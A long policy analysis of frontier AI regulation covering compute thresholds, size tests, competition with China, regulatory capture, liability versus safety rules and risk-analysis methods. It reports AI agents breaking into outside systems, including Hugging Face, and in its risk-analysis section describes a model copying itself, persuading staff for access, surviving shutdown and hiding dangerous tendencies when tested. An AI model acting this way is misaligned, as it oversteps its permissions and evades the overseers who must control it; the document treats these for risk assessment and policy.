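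Aguirre would cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also be strictly liable for harm, while developers of more limited, controllable systems would be protected from that liability. An investor choosing between an autonomous general agent and a tool for designing drugs would then have a financial reason to prefer the tool. Aguirre expects such tools to deliver much of what people want from AI in medicine, science and education.

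Rules have redirected innovation before. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. The market increased low-carbon patenting among the covered companies by as much as 10 per cent, without reducing their patenting in other fields.

The comparison with AI is encouraging but inexact. A factory can measure its carbon emissions and pay for each tonne, but nobody can measure how controllable an AI system is in the same way. A safe harbour would depend on tests that developers might learn to pass without making their systems much safer. Aguirre's caps would also, by design, stop some research altogether. People who expect the greatest benefits to come from AGI itself will still count that as a loss.

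### Small firms and the 10²⁵ line

On 17 October 2026, Sacks criticized on X a draft federal bill circulating in Congress, which press reports attributed to Anthropic. He accepted that some of its ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but wrote that, as drafted, "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", and predicted damage to startups. The post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

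David Sacks objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. On 30 November he added that the leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also argued that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

The word "eventually" matters, because a fixed amount of computing gets cheaper. Suppose, as an illustration, that a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations:

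**10²⁵ ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ $14 million**

If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs about $1.7 million after six years. Many more companies can then afford to exceed the law's threshold, even though the law has not changed.

To see how this affects the burden, suppose also that compliance costs $10 million a year, enough for a team of specialists and an outside evaluator. All the figures in this table are invented.

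| Developer | Largest training run | Computing cost of the run | Compliance cost compared with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup just over the line today | 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 72 per cent |
| Startup just over the line in six years | 10²⁵ FLOP | $1.7 million | Almost six times as much |
| Leading developer today | 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.7 per cent |

A startup with one model would probably spend less on compliance than a leading developer with dozens, so the real difference in burden may be smaller. But some costs, such as writing procedures and hiring someone who understands biological weapons, are nearly as high for a small company as for a large one. By this calculation, Sacks has a sound objection to any law that sets its threshold by compute alone and imposes the same duties on every developer above it.

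#### Adding a test of size

The usual way to spare small firms is to add a test of company size to the compute threshold. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that would impose duties only on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

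Few companies meet both conditions. The Chinese journalist Chen (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The Next Web also reports, in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, that only a small number of developers meet them. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $10 million compliance bill would be 2 per cent of revenue.

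The draft bill is less clear about which developers it covers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a two-tier structure in which anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is a "frontier developer". The $500 million test appears elsewhere in the text. California's law also has two tiers and puts its heaviest duties on the developers with the most revenue, but its compute threshold is ten times higher. Sacks's objection therefore has some force against the draft, depending on what the lower tier has to do, and much less against the framework that preceded it.

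Rijo reports that the definition counts the compute used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which means further training to adapt a model. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model might therefore exceed the threshold after adding very little compute of its own. Congress could avoid this by counting only the compute the startup itself uses.

Sacks made a broader version of the complaint a year earlier, in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.

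Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* defends an Illinois bill that requires outside audits, on the grounds that it applies only to the very largest developers and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The limited scope is a good answer to Sacks, but the endorsements suggest only that two of the richest developers can afford the audits.

Size tests also have drawbacks. The French study suggests that some firms will stay just under whatever limit a legislature sets. That seems less likely at $500 million, since hardly any company would turn away customers to avoid a cost equal to 2 per cent of its revenue. A bigger worry is that a well-funded startup with no sales could spend $900 million a year on research, train a model as capable as the leaders' and still have no duties. A lower revenue limit would leave fewer such gaps but require more small firms to comply.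 Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested about $100 million, a fifth of the company's later figure.

#### Moving the line

Another remedy is to index the compute threshold, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and it would rise as the largest runs grew. Startups that used far less compute than the leaders would never cross it.

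Indexing the threshold suits legislators who want to watch the leading developers, where new dangers will probably appear first, but it works much less well for those who fear a specific ability. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a rival trains one ten times larger. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and Anthropic expects that the amount needed for a dangerous model may fall. If it does, the threshold should be lowered, whereas Sacks's argument implies that it should be raised.

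Tiered rules can reduce this conflict. A small developer above the lower threshold might have to test its model for a few dangerous abilities and report serious incidents, while the largest companies would also have to pay for outside evaluation and publish regular risk reports. If the small developer found a dangerous ability, it would move into the higher tier despite its size. The government might have to run those tests itself, or pay for them, to make sure they were thorough enough.

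### Competition with China

Sacks's remaining objection, also quoted in Fortune, is that approval rules would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". In January 2026, while he was still at the White House, he warned that America could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

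The argument depends on the assumptions that the race is close, that the rules would bind only one side, and that the winner would gain a decisive lead. If all of this is true, even a modest delay could be very harmful. If a government fell behind, its rival might be able to break into its computers, outmatch its weapons or set the terms on which everyone else used AI, and the government would have no later chance to catch up.

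#### How close the race is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A lead this small means the objection deserves an answer, but it is large enough that a short delay would not end it.

What matters is whether delays accumulate. Suppose each new model waits a month before release, but the company goes on developing its successor in the meantime. The public gets every model a month late, and the company's research loses little or no time. If the company instead has to wait a month for permission to start each training run, it loses a month per generation, and after seven generations the average lead has gone. (This assumes that the company can do nothing useful while it waits and that its Chinese rivals never wait at all.)

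The China argument is a stronger objection to requiring approval for training runs than to testing models before release. The American testing scheme falls in between, because it would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the review. That would slow a company that uses its newest model to write most of its software. Duties carried out alongside the work, such as monitoring test environments and reporting incidents, should cause the least delay.

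#### Whether the rules bind only one side

Some of China's AI rules are stricter than American federal law. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering them to the public. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 also call for more monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

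Registration did not prevent Chinese companies from becoming serious competitors. DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, while these rules were in force. The rules may still have slowed DeepSeek down. Sacks says only that China will not adopt the *same* constraints, which is largely true so far. The Chinese rules are mainly about political content and social stability, so a model can satisfy the censors and still be able to help someone attack a power grid.

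American rules can also apply to Chinese companies to some extent. Rijo describes the draft bill as covering developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese company that sold a large model to American customers would presumably have to comply. Enforcing the law would be much harder if the company published the model's weights instead.

The United States can also slow China down through export controls, which restrict China's access to the advanced chips its developers need for large training runs. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Sacks himself was a prominent advocate of loosening these controls. Supporters of looser controls usually argue that China should depend on American chips instead of developing its own, and they may be right. But anyone who thinks a month of testing could lose the race should worry at least as much about selling China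 more computing power.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, shares Sacks's fear of losing to China. He rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he thinks that developers should slow down enough to build AI safely, and that the United States should keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China. The controls would preserve the American lead, which would give developers time to be careful. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline on which the two governments could report AI incidents, though this would fall far short of common rules. His plan depends on the export controls remaining effective, and he runs a company that benefits if Chinese rivals cannot buy chips.

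#### What the winner would get

The belief in a decisive lead is the hardest to test because nobody has had such a lead. Since 2023, followers seem to have usually caught up with any particular model within about a year. Those who hold this belief can answer that this will change once AI does most of the work of improving AI, because a small lead could then grow quickly instead of shrinking.

Aguirre draws the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. He thinks AGI would take power from whoever built it, so a government that won the race would gain nothing it could keep. If he is right, haste is a mistake even for the leader, but Sacks's argument regains much of its strength if AGI can be controlled. The dispute about China therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether developers can control the systems they are racing to build.

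A lead in AI is also worth less if a rival can steal it. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their weights and training systems against outsiders and disloyal staff, and to monitor for "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Companies already have commercial reasons to do this, but a developer whose weights are stolen bears only part of the damage, and its country bears the rest. A legislator concerned about the race with China would therefore have good reason to make these protections mandatory, even while opposing every other duty on development.

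## The objection that regulators know too little, serve incumbents and duplicate existing law

A legislator who thinks duties on development are worth imposing may still doubt that officials would write them well. Critics argue that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules, that the biggest companies will shape the rules, and that courts can already order careless developers to pay damages.

### Rules written too early

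Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the dilemma now named after him. When a technology is new, a government could steer it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his view of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

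According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become visible only after companies have turned it into products and people have adjusted their behaviour to them. By then many people have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. In 2021 a legal limit on what chatbots could do would have met little opposition, but hardly anyone could have said what the limit should be.

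#### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, thinks governments should mostly let people build and sell new things without asking first, which he calls "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) summarises his view as being that government should enforce existing laws and help industry to regulate itself, for example through voluntary standards. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), Thierer links Collingridge's dilemma to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. He is wary of controlling technologies while they are young, which is the remedy the dilemma seems to imply.

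History partly supports him. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The same government left the early internet largely alone, a choice Winter and Bullock think looks better in hindsight. They also accept that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing smoke from other fuels.

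The legal scholar Kevin Frazier gives a more recent example in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). Legislators in Utah and Washington want companies that offer AI companions to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using an AI tool. Frazier points out that nobody knows whether the reminders work, and that users may learn to ignore them. He recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and permissionless innovation for what he calls "Boring AI". He would let regulators intervene at the frontier, but only against "proven, empirical risks".

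Whether a government can wait for a risk to be proven depends on the harm. It can wait for proof that a hiring tool is biased and then compensate the victims, but it can't do that with an epidemic. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that someone can believe governments overregulated nuclear power stations without wanting private citizens to buy nuclear weapons.

#### Precaution

The precautionary principle is the opposite answer to Collingridge. In its strictest form, it forbids any activity that might endanger the public until those who want to do it prove it safe. No important technology could have passed that test when it was new, and the test does not count the harm that prohibition might cause. The EU uses a softer version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Winter and Bullock note that the AI Act's Code of Practice invokes this version, and they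 think it may be compatible with their own approach.

Some scholars defend a stricter version for catastrophes. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the benefits could be infinite too. That is a good reply to the argument about infinity, because a calculation with infinities on both sides has no answer. But it doesn't show that the two chances are equal, and a government could still reasonably demand more caution from a developer whose mistakes nobody could reverse.

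#### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course, in which governments hold back from heavy rules now and prepare to regulate well later. Their argument assumes that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years, but that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. It also assumes that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to become competent at it. The proposal is "radical" because governments would spend almost unlimited money and effort on the preparation.

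Much of that preparation is gathering information. Developers would publish some of what they know about a model's risks and report the more sensitive parts to a government agency. Auditors would check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Employees who warned the government of a serious danger would have legal protection even if nobody had broken a law. The burden could be small. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's account, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

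The agencies would also need people who understand the reports. Companies can pay such people many times a government salary, so Winter and Bullock suggest higher pay, faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding that its American counterpart gets, but Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

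Finally, they want agencies to be able to update the definitions in the law. Their example is the $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed a new bill to lower the threshold.

An illustration shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. Strict rules would cost $40 billion whenever a government adopted them, and would prevent the harm completely. A government that waits will adopt them only if it recognises the danger in time. Its chance of doing so is 20 per cent if it has made no preparations, and 80 per cent if it has spent $2 billion on them. If the harm would be $100 billion, the expected cost of waiting with preparation is

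**2 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100) = $17.6 billion**

The other figures in this table follow in the same way, and all of them rest on invented numbers.

| Policy | Expected cost if the harm would be $100 billion | Expected cost if the harm would be $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| No rules at any point | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| Wait without preparing | $26.4 billion | $242.4 billion |
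| Wait and prepare | $17.6 billion | $71.6 billion |

Preparing is better than waiting in both cases. But for the larger harm, strict rules now lead to the smallest loss, because even a well-prepared government misses the danger one time in five. People who expect a catastrophe with little warning will therefore find Radical Optionality too relaxed.

Critics from the other side worry that officials with the power to regulate will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise these officials, and that most of the proposed measures give them little power to abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused such powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

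A harder problem is deciding when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock say that governments should act once it becomes clear that regulation is needed, but they don't say how to tell when it is, and companies and officials will probably disagree. One tool they mention, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, could help. In 2025, for instance, a legislature could have passed a law imposing strict containment duties once any developer's agents broke into an outside company's systems. Those duties would have begun in July 2026.

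In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) admits that it was hard to design the right policies before AI's most radical effects had appeared. Anthropic and others therefore promoted measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls. By June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei thought these measures were "not enough".

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve his dilemma. Among other things, he recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. He warned that projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure are slow to correct, and that competition between companies or countries could make people stop considering alternatives. Frontier AI has all of these features, so governments may have only a short time in which they can control it easily.

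The objection about timing is strong against writing technical details into a statute, such as a permanent compute threshold or the wording of an hourly notice, but weak against duties to report incidents and monitor test environments. Regulators already know why those duties matter, and the reports would give them some of the knowledge they lack.

### Regulatory capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when rules, or the officials who enforce them, come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Regulation can benefit an established company because it can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales than a small rival can. If the law requires something the company already does, only its competitors have to change. Officials may also depend on the company for technical advice and hope to work there one day.

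#### The charge from Sacks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a five-part federal law on frontier AI that included mandatory risk assessments and outside audits. Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He thought the requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

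VandeHei and Allen reply that AI safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly ones that people can download and modify. That is a reason to consider regulating small models, but it doesn't answer the charge that regulation serves incumbents, since covering small models would add to the burden on small firms. The size test in Anthropic's June framework answers that charge better, though Frazier reports that startups dispute whether revenue-based exemptions spare them.

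Sacks had made a different accusation in September, when Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first called for a slower pace. In a post that Constantin quotes, he told companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He said they could agree not to build superintelligence if they wanted to avoid it. The risk of a cartel is real, because competitors allowed to agree on delaying their products could use the same meetings to keep prices high. But the voluntary agreement Sacks suggests might itself break antitrust law, so his advice is hard to follow. A statute that set the same pace for every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

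#### The charge from Karpf

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, also distrusts Amodei's proposals, but he wants the government to do more. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to the September essay, in which Amodei proposed that independent evaluators should work inside frontier companies with access like an employee's. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. He also thinks Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as rules requiring rivals to adopt its testing and auditing practices.

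Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that legal backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud that destroyed the energy company Enron.

His more specific argument is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluator earns a similar salary instead, he argues, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but would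 not leave Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Amodei's November plan, published after Karpf wrote, addresses part of Karpf's criticism. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to let the government block the training or release of a model. The plan does less to settle who would pay the evaluators. A government could collect a fee from every large developer, assign the evaluators itself, and bar them from joining a company they had recently examined. Recruiting evaluators at government salaries would still be difficult.

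#### Telling self-interest from sincerity

Sacks and Karpf both start from the fact that Anthropic could profit from its own proposals. This alone proves little, because a company that sincerely feared AI would also ask for rules and would probably already follow many of them. Support from competitors is no better evidence. OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay, but they may have done so out of alarm or because they saw the same commercial advantage.

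The sacrifices a company makes before any law requires them are more informative. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. That is a disadvantage in a close race, although six weeks is not long. Karpf's counterexample is that Anthropic did not delay its stock market listing.

The best test of Sacks's charge is probably what protection a company seeks in return. A federal law would be most valuable to an established developer if it cancelled stricter state laws and prevented victims from suing. Amodei asks for neither. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law should not shield a company from liability. This is fairly strong evidence against the charge, at least until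 Congress starts bargaining and Anthropic's lobbyists have to decide what they will accept.

A company's reaction to rules it did not write is also revealing. In 2024 Anthropic's policy team wrote to Californian lawmakers to oppose SB 1047 as it then stood, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. A company can have honest objections to a bad bill, so outsiders would need to compare its private comments on several bills with its public statements. They could check, for example, whether it regularly asks for exemptions that fit its own products, or ever supports a duty that would be harder for it to meet than for its rivals.

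Knowing Amodei's motives would not show whether his plan is good. An audit can reduce risk even if the company that proposed it hoped to burden its competitors, and a sincere proposal may still damage small firms. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason for legislators to seek advice from people who don't work for the companies, publish the drafts that companies send them, and pay for their own experts. But it doesn't justify leaving the rules voluntary, because developers would then write all of them.

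### Whether existing law is enough

Sacks thinks market pressure and product liability already discipline developers. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could do much more with its existing powers. Employment, banking and consumer-protection laws also apply to companies that use AI. If those laws already deter careless developers, new duties would mostly add paperwork.

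#### Shavell's comparison

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gives the standard analysis of when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. He identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can then choose the precautions that suit it. Frontier developers usually know their own models best. But OpenAI's managers did not understand what their agents were doing in May 2026, and a regulator that received reports from every developer might notice patterns that no single company could see.

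Liability is also usually cheaper to administer than regulation. Courts deal only with the few cases in which somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are few developers to check.

Whether a company can pay matters most for catastrophes. As an illustration, suppose that a developer with $10 billion in assets trains a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm:

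**expected loss to society = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion**

**expected payment by the developer = 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million**

The developer can't lose more than it owns, so it faces only a tenth of the expected loss. If it could remove the risk entirely for $400 million, society would gain a net $600 million, but the developer would save only $100 million in expected damages, so it has no financial reason to act. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court's judgment against it can't be fully collected.

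A richer developer would face more of the loss, and one with $100 billion in assets would face all of it. Liability therefore disciplines the largest companies better than it disciplines startups. This is a problem for Sacks, who most wants to spare startups from regulation. Some harms would also be too large for any company to pay for.

The developer may also escape a lawsuit altogether. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered in 2026 didn't notice until Anthropic told them, and a victim who doesn't know about an attack won't sue. Someone harmed by a criminal who used an open-weight model may never learn which model it was. If victims have only an even chance of identifying and successfully suing the developer in the example, its expected payment falls to $50 million.

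In the working-paper version of the same article, Shavell (1983) concludes that society should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he shows why neither method is generally sufficient. Regulators don't know enough to set the right precautions for every company, and lawsuits deter too little when companies can't pay or can avoid being sued. Using both is generally better. A rule can require the precautions that every developer should take, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer that knows of a further danger a reason to do more.

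#### Amodei's position

Amodei wants regulation "*in addition to*" existing product liability, and rejects the claim that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticises Anthropic, agrees. Amodei would hold AI companies liable for harm only when they are negligent, meaning they fail to take reasonable care. The EU's new product rules impose strict liability instead.

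Negligence can give a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose that the developer in the illustration could halve the risk for $80 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard would cut its expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, a saving smaller than the safeguard costs, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, if a court would regard the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would save the developer the whole $100 million, so the purchase would make sense. However, the court has to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that few judges understand. Published standards and risk assessments would help it decide, which is one way regulation supports liability.

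#### The case for liability first

In a blog post, the Institute for Law & AI disagrees with Frazier, who doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to handle AI liability consistently. The institute argues that liability is the most suitable tool for many of the risks and that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation. Its argument is persuasive about risks regulators have not thought of, since a court can award damages for a harm that no rule mentions.

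Supporters of liability can answer the problem of the judgment-proof company by proposing mandatory insurance. Shavell (2005) studies this remedy and minimum asset requirements. In the example, a law could require the developer to insure itself for the full $100 billion. A fair premium would be about $1 billion. The insurer could offer a discount to a developer that had reduced the risk, which would again give the developer a reason to pay for the $400 million precaution.

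This works only if the insurer can judge how careful the developer is. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless companies the same, and a company that has bought full cover will have less reason to be careful. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on, and may refuse to offer $100 billion of cover at any price. A billion-dollar premium would exclude most startups, so compulsory insurance could favour incumbents as much as any regulation Sacks opposes.

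Noema's article offers a more inventive answer to harms that nobody can insure. When an AI system causes a small harm that reveals a much larger danger, a court would make the developer pay for the larger danger as well. In its example, lawsuits leave $900 million of the expected loss uncovered. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model's weakness causes a minor accident first, extra damages of $9 billion after that accident, which the developer could just about afford, would restore the missing incentive, because 10 per cent of $9 billion is $900 million.

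The incidents of July 2026 look like the kind of warning that Noema's article describes. But a court would have had to estimate how much risk of disaster the Hugging Face break-in created, and experts' estimates of such risks differ by large factors. If the chance of a minor accident were only 5 per cent, the extra damages would have to be $18 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so legislators would probably have to change the law first, and relying on liability would then no longer mean relying on existing law.

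Some opponents of regulation distrust liability just as much. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier developers as companies, warns in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that lawsuits could bring the growth of the American software industry to "a dramatic halt". He lists technologies that received legal waivers, including the COVID vaccine and SpaceX's rocket launches. He observes in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* that the United States has governed foundational technologies such as railways with federal standards and strict limits on liability for other people's misuse. Developers may well ask for a similar arrangement, so legislators who rely on liability should expect pressure to weaken it.

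Existing law is probably sufficient, or nearly so, where the harm is limited, the victim can identify who caused it and the company can pay. Most complaints about biased hiring tools or faulty products meet these conditions, although bias is difficult to prove. Existing law is not sufficient for catastrophes or for intrusions that victims never notice. A contributor to Lawfare would therefore probably prefer administrative regulation to tort law for frontier AI if forced to choose, while keeping an important secondary role for the courts.

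A legislature that uses both regulation and liability still has to decide what happens when a developer obeys every rule and causes harm anyway. If compliance were a complete defence, the developer would have no legal reason to deal with a danger the regulator had overlooked. If compliance were no defence at all, the developer could spend heavily on the required precautions and then learn in court that they were the wrong ones. Courts could instead treat compliance as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. This would fit Amodei's position and give developers some benefit from following the rules.

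## Carrying out a risk analysis while a model is being built

A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would want to see the developer's risk analysis, and so would a regulator deciding whether a training run may start. Safety engineers have long written such analyses for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and the steps are much the same in every field. The team sets the scope, identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. It then measures the model's abilities and tendencies, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, compares that estimate with a limit, and records the result.

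AI developers can borrow many risk assessment techniques from other industries. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, found more than 100 in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten. They expect risk managers in those industries to find the ten obvious. They don't think the ten are enough for catastrophic risks, which also require tests designed for AI models.

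### Setting the scope

The team starts by writing down what it is analysing, including the stage of development, the tools the model will have and the people who will use it. The description should be specific enough to show what to examine, such as "every saved version of the model during reinforcement learning, with permission to run code but not to use the internet" rather than "our new coding model". The team should also choose its limit at this point, because people who already know the results may be tempted to pick one that the model meets.

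The output is a short document stating the scope, the safety goals and the limit. A common mistake is to describe only the product the company means to sell. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A scope can also leave out the company's own use of the model, such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

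The risk analysis should also cover contractors and suppliers. There is no standard way to list everything an AI system depends on, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so dangers can go unnoticed where one organisation's responsibility ends and another's begins. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing firm was one such danger.

### Identifying hazards

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. For a general-purpose model, it may be an ability (such as finding flaws in software), a tendency (such as deceiving people) or a circumstance (such as a live internet connection). The team needs to list all three kinds, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with abilities and tendencies and treat circumstances less systematically. This is a serious weakness, because an ability that is harmless on an isolated machine can be dangerous on a connected one.

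A team can draw up the list by sorting risks into categories and looking for gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid of the technical causes of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the routes from there to catastrophe, and found that earlier work had not covered some combinations. A cell may be empty because the combination is impossible or because nobody has thought about it, and the team has to find out which. Good categories take time to develop; for example, another Google DeepMind classification, of risks from language models, has 23 authors. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping at least two classifications, since any single one will probably miss something.

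In scenario analysis, the team works forwards from possible futures. It picks two uncertain developments, such as whether rivals publish their models' weights and whether governments start to require approval for training runs, and asks what new dangers each of the four possible combinations would bring. It can do the same for emergencies, such as the theft of a model. There is little evidence that these scenarios come true, so the technique is more useful for preparing for events than for predicting them.

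The fishbone method works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. The team writes the event at the "head" of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment and procedures. It then keeps asking how each cause might arise, until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett suggest using the method to plan tests of AI agents, and asking whether there are moments, such as a change of shift, when nobody is checking what the model is doing.

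Public databases of AI incidents can suggest further hazards. But most of their reports are voluntary, so the databases show which incidents attracted attention, not necessarily which are the most likely or the most serious.

### Modelling how a hazard leads to harm

Next the team traces the path from each hazard to the harm it could cause. Suppose the hazard is that a model can find flaws in software, and the harm is an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers. For that harm to occur, someone has to attempt the attack, the model's help has to be good enough to make it work, and both the developer's safeguards and outside barriers, such as the hospital's own security, have to fail. The team records the path in a diagram or description, with every link specific enough to test or estimate. Teams often skip the steps in between and go straight from "the model can write malicious code" to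 "catastrophe", which leaves them with nothing to measure and no idea where to add a safeguard.

#### Bow ties and causal maps

A bow-tie diagram is the simplest tool for this step. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a model that copies itself during training, which goes in the middle of the diagram. Its possible causes go on the left, such as the model having access to spare hardware or persuading an employee to grant access. The team writes preventive measures between the causes and the event, such as cutting the machines off from outside networks or requiring two people to approve any access. The consequences go on the right. For example, a copy might survive when staff shut down the original, or nobody might know how many copies exist. Measures that limit the damage, such as software that detects copies, go between the event and its consequences. The diagram makes it easy to see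 when a cause has no measure in front of it.

The diagram shows only linear chains of cause and effect. When dangers reinforce each other, a team can draw a causal map instead. People write events on sticky notes or in shared software, group them, and draw arrows to show how they influence each other. A map might show that a model's awareness of being tested makes its other dangerous tendencies harder to detect. In that case, the team should test for that awareness early.

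#### Techniques that need failure rates

Engineers in older industries often put numbers on their diagrams. A fault tree, for example, starts from the harm and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An attack might succeed only if both a filter and a human reviewer miss it. If the filter misses one attack in ten, the reviewer misses one in twenty, and the two fail independently, one attack in 200 succeeds. Several other techniques use similar arithmetic.

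| Technique | What the team does | What it must know to get a number |
|---|---|---|
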